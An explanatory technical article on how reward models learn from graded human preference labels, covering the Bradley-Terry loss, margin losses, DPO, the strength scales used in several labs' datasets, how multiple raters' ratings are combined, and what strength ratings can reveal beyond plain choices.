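# Graded preference strength scales and margin losses for reward models

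## What is a graded preference label, and how does a reward model learn from comparisons?

Developers of AI assistants collect human judgments of their models' answers, mostly as comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two responses, then says which response is better. Many developers also ask how much better it is, and offer a short list of options such as "slightly better" and "much better". Each option is a strength category. A graded preference label records both the preference direction (which response the rater prefers) and the preference strength (how much better the rater says it is). Such comparisons are the training data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits with the success of ChatGPT.

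*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which presents a dataset from NVIDIA, includes some of the worked examples given to raters. In one, the prompt is a request to describe photosynthesis, explain how light intensity affects it, and say how plants have adapted. Response 1 describes the two stages of photosynthesis in a numbered list, then low light and high light under separate bullet points. Response 2 gives much the same information in three short paragraphs. The label is that Response 1 is slightly better, and the written reason is that both responses are correct but the first has better style and formatting and adds some facts.

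Another of their examples has a label with the same direction but a different strength. The prompt is a request for a list of four actions that increase oxygen emission, lettered in lower case from "d" onwards. Response 1 complies, while Response 2 uses capital letters and recommends exercise on the mistaken ground that faster respiration releases oxygen. Response 1 is labelled "much better". The gap in quality is clearly wider in this pair than in the first, but the standard way of training on such pairs does not use that difference.

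### Reward models

A reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number, the score. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small layer that converts the model's internal representation at the last token of the text into a score.

Scores have two main uses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the developer keeps the top one. In reinforcement learning, the language model in training (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is to maximize

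average score − β × (divergence of the policy from its starting point)

where β is a constant that the developer picks. The second term is there because a reward model is only a stand-in for people. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), it stops the policy from drifting too far from the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps the responses varied.

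### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Raters who compare responses choose between them but don't score them, so training needs a rule that connects choices to scores. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to a 1928 paper by Ernst Zermelo on rating chess players; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. The model gives each competitor a positive worth, and the chance that one beats another is its worth divided by the sum of both worths. A player with three times an opponent's worth has a three in four chance of winning.

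For reward models it is convenient to let the score be the logarithm of the worth. Write Δ for the reward gap, the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. The model then becomes

P(preferred response wins) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

where σ is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Put another way, the gap is the logarithm of the odds. It follows that gaps add up and odds multiply: if raters favor A over B by 2 to 1 and B over C by 3 to 1, they must favor A over C by 6 to 1. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1955 that one can start from this multiplication rule and derive the whole model.

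The meaning of the probability is less obvious when the competitors are pieces of text. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that would justify the formula. Every response has a fixed true value. Each rater perceives that value with some personal bias and picks the response that seems higher in value. The differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. Under these assumptions, σ(Δ) is the share of raters who would pick the preferred response, so a gap of 3 means that about 95 in 100 would pick it, even if none of them would call it "much better".

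The loss comes from maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward model's parameters so that the choices raters actually made are as probable as possible. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of all the choices together is the product of the σ(Δ) terms. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns something to maximize into something to minimize. Each pair then contributes

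loss = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ))

with natural logarithms. The table gives its value at four gaps. The last column is the slope of the loss without its sign, which is how hard the pair pushes the gap upwards during training.

| Reward gap Δ | Probability σ(Δ) | Loss −log σ(Δ) | Push on the gap, 1 − σ(Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
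| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

The loss for a pair scored in the wrong order by 1 is about four times the loss for a pair scored in the right order by 1. Once the gap in the right order reaches 3, widening it further barely lowers the loss. The loss never quite reaches zero, so training on a single pair always pushes the gap wider, however weakly.

Disagreement among raters should limit the gaps between reward scores. If 73 raters in 100 preferred one response and 27 the other, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1. Preference datasets rarely contain that kind of evidence. Sun and colleagues contrast them with the public arenas that rank chatbots, where 130 models had played an average of more than 26,000 matches each. In reward modeling, a response is typically compared only once, with one other response. The reward model must therefore estimate from thousands of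 other pairs how much raters would disagree about a choice. Developers also limit the growth of the gaps by stopping training early. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to make a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

For each of the two NVIDIA examples, this loss uses only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, so the rater's "slightly" or "much" doesn't affect it. If the reward model currently gives both pairs a gap of 1, each pair contributes a loss of 0.313 and a gradient of magnitude 0.269 with respect to the gap. A trained reward model may well end up with a wider gap on the oxygen list, because responses that break an explicit instruction lose repeatedly across a dataset. That wider gap would come from the pattern of choices, not from the rater's stated strength of preference.

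Lambert says the most common practice is to reduce labels to chosen and rejected, even when raters gave graded answers. The best-known alternative, from Meta's Llama 2, subtracts a margin from the gap between the two responses' reward scores inside the loss. According to Lambert, no method of using the extra information has become standard.

### Scores without a zero

Since the loss depends only on Δ, adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. The added amount can even differ between prompts, as Rafailov and colleagues note, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A score of 4.5 therefore has no absolute meaning, and the loss doesn't establish that a 4.5 on one prompt is better than a 2 on another. Developers who want a fixed zero point must set it themselves. Before reinforcement learning, the InstructGPT researchers shifted all scores so that responses written by human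 labelers averaged 0 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

If every score doubles, a gap of 1 becomes a gap of 2, and the predicted probability rises from 73% to 88%. The loss therefore determines the scale of the scores but not their zero point.

The unit of the scores matters for some uses but not others. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the responses, and Sun and colleagues argue from this that a reward model need only rank responses correctly. Reinforcement learning with the objective above does depend on the unit, because doubling every score has the same effect on that objective as halving β, the weight on staying close to the starting point. Any training method that widens the gaps between scores can therefore change the resulting policy, even if it ranks every pair the same way.

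### Measuring a reward model

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs not used in training in which the model scores the chosen response higher. Random scores would get 50%. A perfect result is often impossible because people disagree about the right answers. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on several older test sets at between 60 and 70%.

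Pairwise accuracy, like the plain loss, ignores preference strength, and it also ignores the size of the reward gap. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one reward model scored three explanations of the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment. The correct explanation, which said that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. A copy that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" scored 4.47, and a longer version of this wrong answer scored 4.66. Pairwise accuracy counts the comparison with the longer answer as a full failure and the comparison with the shorter one as a full success, even though a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.01 would give the correct answer barely more than a 50% chance of being preferred.

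Research on margins often uses two benchmarks. RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected response that people have checked. RM-Bench, from Liu and colleagues, has wrong answers with subtle errors and gives every answer in three styles (short, long, and long with Markdown formatting), so testers can compare a plain correct answer with a polished wrong one. Its "hard" score is the accuracy on pairs where style favors the wrong answer. Skywork-Reward, a leading model when the benchmark came out, averaged 70.1% overall but did worse than guessing on the hard pairs, with 46.6%.

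Small differences in RewardBench scores deserve some suspicion. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) dropped the benchmark because top models had passed 95% and parts of it contain clues to which response was chosen. In its math problems, for example, the chosen answers are in a LaTeX box and the rejected ones follow a heading, so a model could tell them apart by layout. RM-Bench has also become much easier for newer models, and *Skill-RM* (2026) lists a later Skywork model at 92.8%. The same model scores 84.1% on RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to RewardBench in which most questions have one right response among four and guessing scores 25%.

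A method that adds a point of accuracy also does not necessarily produce a better assistant, which is what developers want. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark closely tracked the results of best-of-N sampling. The relationship was less consistent for reinforcement learning, where a high-scoring reward model could still produce a poor policy if the two came from different families of base model. *UXBench Pro* (2026) cites work on another benchmark, RMB, in which ordinary pairwise accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the trained model.

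### Direct preference optimization

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward function, the policy that maximizes the objective above has a known form, and one can solve that form for the reward. The result is β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y on prompt x, and π₀ is the same probability under a fixed reference model, normally the policy's own starting point. The logarithmic part is the implicit reward. In a gap between two responses to the same prompt the extra term cancels, so the DPO loss is again −log σ(Δ), with

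Δ = β log[π(chosen | x) / π₀(chosen | x)] − β log[π(rejected | x) / π₀(rejected | x)]

At the start of training, the two models are identical, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the gap rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.626.

DPO inherits this loss, so it too ignores whether a rater chose "slightly better" or "much better." Using strength ratings makes sense only if they carry reliable information beyond the choice itself, and raters may use the categories too inconsistently for that. Training on the ratings must also produce a better model than training on direction alone. Reliable ratings do not guarantee this improvement, since a reward model may already learn most of what they contain from the choices.

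## Which strength scales have been used, and how are the answers combined?

Statisticians worked with graded comparisons decades before reward models existed. In 1952 Henry Scheffé published an analysis of variance for them, a method that divides the variation in scores among its possible causes. Jameel (2025), in *Developing Multiple Paired Comparisons Model for Analysis of Variance Technique*, describes the design and applies it to potato chips. Each judge tastes two products and gives one of seven answers, from a strong preference for the first (3) through no preference (0) to a strong preference for the second (−3). Half the judges taste the pair in one order and half in the other.

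Reversing the order separates a preference for the product from a preference for whichever is tasted first. In Jameel's data, the 15 judges who tasted chip A before chip B gave an average of −0.2, a faint preference for B. The 15 who tasted B first gave an average of 1.2, also in favor of B. Half the difference between the two averages, 0.7, is the preference for B. Half their sum, 0.5, is the advantage of being tasted first, although Jameel found no significant effect of order over all the pairs. This calculation assumes that a strong preference counts exactly three times as much as a slight one, and some AI developers have since made the same assumption.

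*Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) reprints data from an early use of such a scale, a 1958 experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon. Of their 300 answers, 70 were strong preferences, 135 moderate, 52 mild and 43 "no preference", so these raters usually stated a preference even though they could choose not to.

Telephone engineers use much the same scale to rate speech quality. In a method called comparison category rating, a listener hears two samples in random order and rates the second against the first, from 3 ("much better") through 0 ("about the same") to −3 ("much worse"). The ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, added an annex on this method when it revised *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* in 1996, published as Recommendation P.800, which is still in force.

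*Research Related to New Audiovisual Quality Recommendation* (Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, 2011), a review by a US government laboratory, advised against changing the number of levels in a rating scale, because extra levels made the task harder without making the results more accurate. The evidence came mainly from people rating one video at a time, so it applies only indirectly to comparisons. The review also recommended at least 24 raters per test in a controlled room. Reward-model datasets typically have one to five raters per pair, and far more pairs to rate.

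### Scales for language models

OpenAI's scale comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts. Anthropic's comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), in which raters chatted with a model and picked one of two replies at each turn. Meta used one scale to collect Llama 2's training data and another, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), to evaluate finished models. NVIDIA used the same scale for both HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference (2025). *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes the labels in MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 pairs.

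| Data | Steps | Wording | Tie allowed? | What happened to the strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | 9 | How confident the labeler is that summary A is better than B, or the converse | Yes | Selected confident labels for the validation set |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | At least 2 in each direction | Strength of preference for the more helpful (or more harmful) reply | No ties in the dataset | Weakest answers dropped, all others weighted equally |
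| Llama 2, training | 4, after choosing a winner | "Significantly better", "better", "slightly better", "negligibly better / unsure" | No, but the lowest step includes "unsure" | Set the margin in the loss |
| Llama 3, evaluation | 7 | "Much better", "better", "slightly better", "about the same" | Yes | Only "better" and "much better" counted as wins |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 6, plus "neither response is valid" | "Much better", "better", "slightly better" | No | Averaged over raters, then tested as a margin and as a weight |
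| HelpSteer3-Preference | 6, plus "neither response is valid" | "Much better", "better", "slightly better" | No | Averaged over raters |
| MultiPref | 5 | "Significantly better", "slightly better", or a tie | Yes | Varies with the study |

NVIDIA's scale uses the same words and numbers as the telephone scale, but has no zero. On both scales, positive numbers favor the second item.

OpenAI's question concerns the labeler's confidence, while the others concern how much better one response is. These can differ, since a labeler can be quite sure that one summary is only slightly better. The lowest step of Llama 2's scale combines the two, because "negligibly better" describes the responses and "unsure" describes the rater. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, a strong answer means that the chosen reply was much worse, because raters were trying to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful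 reply.

OpenAI set a separate confidence cut-off for each labeler, since the same confidence level could mean different things from different people. Above the cut-off, the researchers could expect the labeler's choices to match the researchers' own 80% of the time. They used only labels above these cut-offs to pick the best reward model. They also trained on the less confident labels, because including them still helped, though less than including confident ones. Anthropic instead discarded every comparison with the weakest available strength. OpenAI's result suggests that this loses useful training data, although it concerns summaries rather than open-ended chat.

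The numbers researchers assign to the steps are also conventions. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) codes MultiPref's separate ratings of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. The strongest preference therefore counts twice as much as the weakest, compared with three times as much on NVIDIA's scale. For the overall preference, the paper ignores strength and records only which response was preferred or that the two tied.

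Meta's rule for evaluating Llama 3 does not count "slightly better" as a win, so a model rated slightly better on every prompt would have a win rate of zero. This may be a sensible guard against noise in an evaluation, but if the rule were used to prepare training data, it would discard every pair in which the difference was small but real.

### Defining the steps and forcing a choice

NVIDIA published the rules it gave raters for HelpSteer2-Preference. Raters put instruction following first, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. They were to choose "slightly better" only when the responses did not differ in instruction following or correctness, and the remaining difference was minor or a matter of taste. The cases for "better" included a clear winner over a response that was still acceptable. "Much better" was for when only one answer was correct, though major differences in readability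 could also justify it.

These steps depend on the kind of fault as well as its size. Under the rules, a single wrong fact can separate two responses by as much as a complete failure to follow the instructions. The boundary between "slightly better" and "better" is unclear even in the worked examples. The photosynthesis pair from the previous section is rated "slightly better", although the winner had better formatting and additional facts. A pair of short answers on the benefits of renewable energy is rated "better", and the only reason given is that one could prefer the first for its extra information about the transition from fossil fuels. It is hard to see why the second pair is rated higher on the scale.

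Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to discourage raters from staying neutral and make them look harder at small differences. Raters could decline to rank a pair only by choosing "neither response is valid", which was for pairs too bad to be worth ranking. In their example, the question is what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The responses are 8 pm and 10 pm, but the correct answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving.

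Raters who found two responses equal in every other way were told to prefer the shorter one. Some "slightly better" labels are therefore ties settled by length, but a reward model is trained on them as if they were real preferences. The rule may help limit wordiness, but it consistently biases the weakest category towards shorter responses.

A forced choice hides an unknown number of ties. The main analysis in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* covers 4,847 individual judgments from MultiPref, where raters could declare a tie, and about 27% of them are ties. MultiPref's prompts and raters were different from NVIDIA's, so the figure is only a rough guide.

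### Combining several raters into one label

OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison. Taking the most common answer of three labelers brought the labels closer to the researchers' own choices, but the team preferred to use the labor to label more comparisons. NVIDIA instead asked three to five people to rate each pair independently. Wang and colleagues then combined each pair's ratings into one label for HelpSteer2-Preference.

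1. Keep the three ratings that are most similar to each other.
2. Drop the pair if the highest and lowest of the three differ by more than two. This removed 10% of pairs.
3. Average the three ratings and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Drop the pair if the result is zero. This applied to 22% of the pairs that remained.

For a pair with the ratings [−3, −1, 2, 3], where negative numbers favor Response 1, the three most similar ratings are −1, 2 and 3. Their average is 1.33, which would round to 1, or "Response 2 is slightly better". But they span 4 points, so the pair is discarded. That seems right, since the raters were split two to two and one on each side felt strongly.

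A pair rated [−1, −1, 1] passes the second step with a spread of exactly 2. Its average is −0.33, which rounds to zero, so the last step removes it. NVIDIA didn't let raters choose zero (a tie), so every zero in the combined data comes from averaging the ratings of people who disagreed.

Working through the possible combinations shows how strict the procedure is about direction. If three ratings include both signs, the only way to stay within two points is for all of them to be 1 or −1, and any such mixture rounds to zero. So wherever three ratings were available, all three ratings behind a surviving label favor the same response. (Fewer than 10% of pairs had less than three usable ratings.)

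The procedure is much less strict about strength. Ratings of [1, 1, 3] average 1.67 and become "better", although nobody chose "better". Of the ten possible combinations of three ratings on the same side, six have averages that round to 2. A final label of "much better" requires at least two raters to choose it and none to choose less than "better". The middle category therefore includes a good deal of disagreement about strength, and a developer who gives it a fixed margin treats all these cases alike.

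Keeping the closest three ratings can also hide dissent. If five raters give [−3, −3, 1, 1, 1], the procedure would keep the three 1s, which have no spread, and label Response 2 slightly better, even though two raters called Response 1 much better. Such cases may be rare, but they make the spread of the remaining ratings a poor measure of how much all the raters agreed.

The spread filter left 9,125 pairs, and removing the zeros reduced them to 7,118. Wang and colleagues excluded the zeros because low-confidence preferences might add noise to training. However, the reward model then can't learn from the split votes to keep some score gaps small, because each remaining pair has only a single preference direction.

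HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 pairs and used more than 6,400 raters, but its procedure is nearly the same as the earlier dataset's. One change is that Wang and colleagues removed a pair if any rater answered "neither response is valid", whereas NVIDIA had ignored that answer in the earlier dataset and kept the pair's other ratings. Wang and colleagues also left pairs whose combined rating rounds to zero out of their own training but published them, so other researchers can use them as ties.

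Some researchers prefer to keep the disagreement between raters. *Diverging Preferences* identifies the MultiPref pairs on which raters favored different responses and at least one of them felt strongly. These disagreements may reflect differences in what people want, but averaging would treat most of them as measurement error.

### How raters spread their answers

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the most common combined label is zero, and labels become less common towards "much better" on either side. Response 2 won slightly more often than Response 1, with 41.6% of all pairs, including zeros, compared with 36.5%. Most of the difference is in the weakest category, where Response 2 was slightly better in 18.5% of pairs and Response 1 in 14.8%. For the two stronger categories together, the shares are 23.1% and 21.7%.

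Wang and colleagues suggest either that stronger language models wrote more of the second responses or that raters favored whichever response they read last. The concentration in "slightly better" fits the second explanation, because reading order should matter most when raters have little else to decide on. It doesn't rule out the first, since a small difference in average quality would also affect mainly the close cases. Scheffé's design, in which half the raters see each pair in reverse order, would have made it possible to measure the effect of position directly.

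The lopsidedness is small. A reward model scores each response separately, so it cannot learn to prefer the second position, but a position effect still makes some of the weak labels wrong.

The shape of the distribution varies more between datasets than the lean does. In the general, science and code parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, the labels have two peaks, near "better" on each side. The multilingual part has a single peak near zero, like HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the vendors. Scale AI supplied the raters for the first three parts and may have trained them, openly or not, to give firmer judgments, while Translated supplied the multilingual raters. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the models would differ less on them, because the prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' ChatGPT conversations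 from before April 2023.

Neither explanation fits all the data. Scale AI also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, whose labels have one peak. The code prompts also came from ShareGPT, but the code labels have two peaks. Perhaps Scale AI's instructions changed between the projects, or code from different models differs more sharply in quality than prose does. Either way, the same scale with the same wording produced noticeably different mixtures of labels. If a developer pools the parts and converts each category to a fixed margin, English chat will get larger margins on average than Korean or French chat, possibly for reasons unrelated to the responses.

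### Weaker ratings as the models improve

The mixture can also change within one project. Meta collected Llama 2's preference data in 14 weekly batches, and as the chat model improved, newer versions wrote the responses. The share of "negligibly better / unsure" ratings rose sharply over the batches, while the share of "significantly better" fell, even though Meta tried to keep the two responses diverse by drawing them from different model variants and varying the sampling temperature.

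Meta attributes the shift to raters finding it harder to choose between two good responses. That is probably the main cause, but Meta also deliberately moved its raters from simple prompts to complex ones and kept adding new raters. The trend therefore can't show how much of the shift is due to the model alone.

Whatever the cause, a fixed scale yields less information about strength as more ratings fall in its bottom step. Suppose a developer codes Llama 2's four steps as 3, 2, 1 and 0, and early ratings are spread evenly over them. The average is 1.5. If half the later ratings fall in the bottom step and the rest are spread evenly over the other three, the average drops to 1, and half the pairs carry no extra weight. Anthropic's rule of discarding the weakest answers would be worse, because it would remove a growing share of the data the developer had paid for.

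The later batches were also much larger. The last four contain about 55% of Meta's 1.4 million comparisons, so the drift affects most of the dataset.

Pooling the batches causes another problem, because the "significantly better" labels come disproportionately from early pairs, which weaker models wrote. The reward model will next be used to score responses from the newest model, and raters place most differences between those responses in the bottom two steps of the scale. A scale with more steps at the weak end would suit these comparisons better, provided that raters could use the finer steps consistently.

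## What does a strength rating say that a plain choice does not?

Ratings of preference strength are easy to misread because strength tends to rise and fall with confidence, which is how sure the rater is of the choice, and with agreement, which is the share of raters who would make the same choice.

### Strength, confidence and agreement

One MultiPref prompt asks for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. *Diverging Preferences* uses the two replies as an example of raters disagreeing over taste. Suppose half of all readers love the first reply and find the second clumsy, while the other half feel the opposite. Every reader would confidently answer "much better", yet agreement would be as low as possible. In real data, raters strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, although the HelpSteer2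 figure comes from separate scores for each response rather than direct comparisons.

The pattern reverses when two answers are identical except for one obvious misspelling. Nearly everyone will confidently pick the clean one and call it slightly better. A rater can also be sure of the strength but not the choice. For example, they may know that one of two long proofs contains a fatal error, and so is much worse, without knowing which.

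*Judging with Confidence* (2025) separates each rater's own probability of choosing a response from the average over all raters. An average of 50% can come from raters who are all undecided or from two equal groups that always choose opposite responses. Asking each person twice would tell these cases apart, since undecided raters would repeat their answer only half the time. With one comparison per person, the two cases produce the same data, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Strength ratings do distinguish them, as long as the developer keeps each rater's answer instead of averaging the answers.

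### How choices reveal the size of a gap

The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of a reward gap only from how often choices disagree. Suppose everyone prefers response A to B, B to C, and A to C. The loss is the sum of three terms, one for each pair, and the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps.

| Gap between A and B | Gap between B and C | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.753 |
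| 2 | 4 | 0.148 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.148 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.100 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.005 |

Gaps of 2 and 4 fit as well as gaps of 4 and 2, so we can't tell from the data which step is larger. Doubling any of these sets of gaps lowers the loss, so the best-fitting gaps grow without limit. For a fixed distance between A and C, the loss is lowest when B is halfway between them. If each response had its own free score, a penalty on large scores would therefore put B in the middle, even without evidence that the two steps are equal.

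Some disagreement solves the problem, because split votes keep the gaps finite. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the general condition that a chain of wins must lead from every response to every other, so even the worst response has to win sometimes.

Suppose that raters call A much better than B, and B slightly better than C. If the categories mean the same thing for both pairs, the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C. The gaps could be 4 and 2, or 40 and 2, but not 2 and 4. The labels rank the gaps but don't give their sizes. To get numbers, a developer must assume distances between the categories or estimate them, as *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) proposes. Strength ratings can also imply a preference between two responses that nobody compared. As Kaufmann and colleagues note, if A is much better than C but only slightly better than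 B, then B must be better than C.

Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, tried a version of this with three routes across a grid: a good one, one that crossed a bad square, and one that crossed a slightly worse square. A Bradley-Terry method given all three comparisons failed to learn that the good route was far better than both of the others. They then specified that the gap between the first and second routes was about twice the gap between the second and third, and tuned margins until the learned rewards matched, which improved the result. The experiment shows that margins can put a known ratio into a reward function, but not that people's ratings would supply the right ratio.

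The ratio matters whenever a policy's responses vary. Suppose one policy always gives B, while another gives A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time. The second has the higher average score only if the step from B to A is more than two thirds of the step from C to B. Sun and colleagues' argument that correct ranking is enough doesn't apply to choices like this.

### Noise that varies between prompts

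Even frequent disagreement does not reveal the gap itself. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, model a rater's impression of a response as its true reward plus a random error, multiplied by a noise scale q that depends on the prompt. Their assumption about the errors gives

P(preferred response wins) = σ(Δ / q)

where Δ is the true reward gap. A gap of 1 with q = 1 and a gap of 3 with q = 3 both give 73%. The first might be a small difference that is fairly easy to see, and the second a serious error in a technical answer that raters often miss. No number of choices can separate the two cases, because multiplying Δ and q by the same number leaves the probability unchanged.

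If q were the same for every prompt, this would affect only the unit of the scores. If q varies, a reward model that assumes a single noise level will understate the gaps on prompts that raters find hard. Under this model of rater choice, a rater's confidence should follow Δ / q, which can already be estimated from enough choices. Strength ratings should follow Δ itself, so they would add information that choices lack. That is a reason to ask raters how much better a response is rather than how sure they are.

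Khorasani and colleagues also prove when known margins would determine q, taking (Δ − m) / q as given for each pair, where m is the margin. These quantities determine q unless the margins are differences between fixed numbers, one for each response. Suppose the margins are 3 for A over B and 1 for B over C. If the margin for A over C is 4, assigning 4, 1 and 0 to A, B and C reproduces all three margins, and q remains unknown. If the margin for A over C is only 3, because the rating scale stops there, q can be calculated. The result in this example is hard to trust because it depends on the scale's ceiling.

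The theorem doesn't show that strength labels measure noise. Raters do not supply the quantities it takes as given, and most prompts in the training data have only one pair of responses, which is not enough to determine q. Khorasani and colleagues instead estimate a relative scale for training from many prompts together.

### Trade-offs between prompts

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that plain choices cannot identify the best model when improving one answer makes another worse. In its example, one model avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, a gain worth 100. A second model is slightly better on two other prompts, gains worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is far more useful.

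No algorithm that uses only plain choices between responses can always pick the best available model. The proof uses two models and two prompts, with each model better on one prompt. Two developers may agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their datasets would be identical, so the algorithm must give both developers the same model, which is the wrong model for one of them.

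The theorem concerns one developer's preferences, not disagreement among users. It matters in practice only if training has to sacrifice performance on some prompts to improve it on others. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples during DPO training and found that the loss rose on 27% of them. This fits their account, but ordinary failures to generalize could also raise the loss on some examples.

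The proof also treats each choice as certain. Whitfill and Slocum argue that repeated, noisy choices can still fail to reveal the sizes of the gaps, though a defender of the Bradley-Terry model could reply that they would. Nearly everyone would reject both an obvious misspelling and dangerous medical advice, so choice frequencies would make the two faults look equally important. This seems right, even with unlimited data.

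They also object to ordinary rating scales, because a 5 is not meaningfully five times a 1. Instead, they ask raters to state how much they would pay for the better response. They prove that training on enough of these amounts finds the best model, assuming each extra dollar has the same value to the rater. The raters stated amounts but did not pay them.

One experiment tests the argument directly. The two models differed on only three prompts, so raters could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the dollar amounts favored the preferred model in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for DPO on plain choices. The two methods disagreed in only 48 of 401 cases, so plain choices were usually enough to favor the same model.

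### Users who care to different degrees

Differences among users create another problem. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user gives every response a value between 0 and 1, and that the aim is to maximize the average value. A user picks one response over another with probability σ(κ × difference in value), where κ sets how reliably users pick the response they value more.

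Suppose κ = 5, and 20% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority picks A 99% of the time and the majority picks it 38% of the time, so A wins almost half its comparisons. Yet A's average value is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for every other response. The minority cares ten times as much, but its choices are only about four times as far from 50%, because the sigmoid flattens as the difference in value grows.

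With exact ties, many possible responses and one choice per user, no method can find A except by luck. Gölz and colleagues prove that when κ is large, the best achievable average value can be about κ/2 times what any method guarantees. Besides strength ratings, another possible remedy is to collect more comparisons from each person. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences, if the preferences meet some structural conditions.

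Strength ratings could even make matters worse if the categories are assigned the wrong numbers. Suppose 20% of raters say A is "much better" and 80% say the alternative is "slightly better". If these ratings are coded as 3 and 1, the average is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, which counts against A. "Much better" would have to count more than four times as much as "slightly better" for the average to favor A.

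### Less variable labels

Another argument for finer labels doesn't depend on how much anyone cares. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) codes each label as a number from 0 to 1 and assumes that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. For a share of 80%, the table shows one way raters could satisfy this assumption on each of three scales.

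| Available labels | Answers | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 80% give 1, 20% give 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 60% give 1, 40% give 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 20% give 1, 80% give 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.01 |

Less variable labels leave less noise for a reward model to fit. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, switching from binary to graded labels never increases Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random noise. It may not reduce it either, because raters could ignore the middle options. In their experiments, a small Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 76.7% with binary labels to 81.0% with five levels. But they generated these labels from a larger reward model in a way that satisfied the assumption, so the result shows how much such labels would help if people could provide them.

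The assumption also makes the rating a measure of how many people would agree with the choice. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. A rater who followed this instruction would call the two poems a tie and put the misspelling near the top of the scale. NVIDIA told its raters to use "slightly better" for minor differences, so the variance argument doesn't automatically apply to their labels.

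### Whether ratings are comparable

People may use the same scale differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which studies aesthetic judgments, found that raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 when they scored items separately. One rater gave an extreme score (1 or 5) 10% of the time, and another 81%. Having raters compare items reduced this variation, but the share of ties still ranged from zero to 26%.

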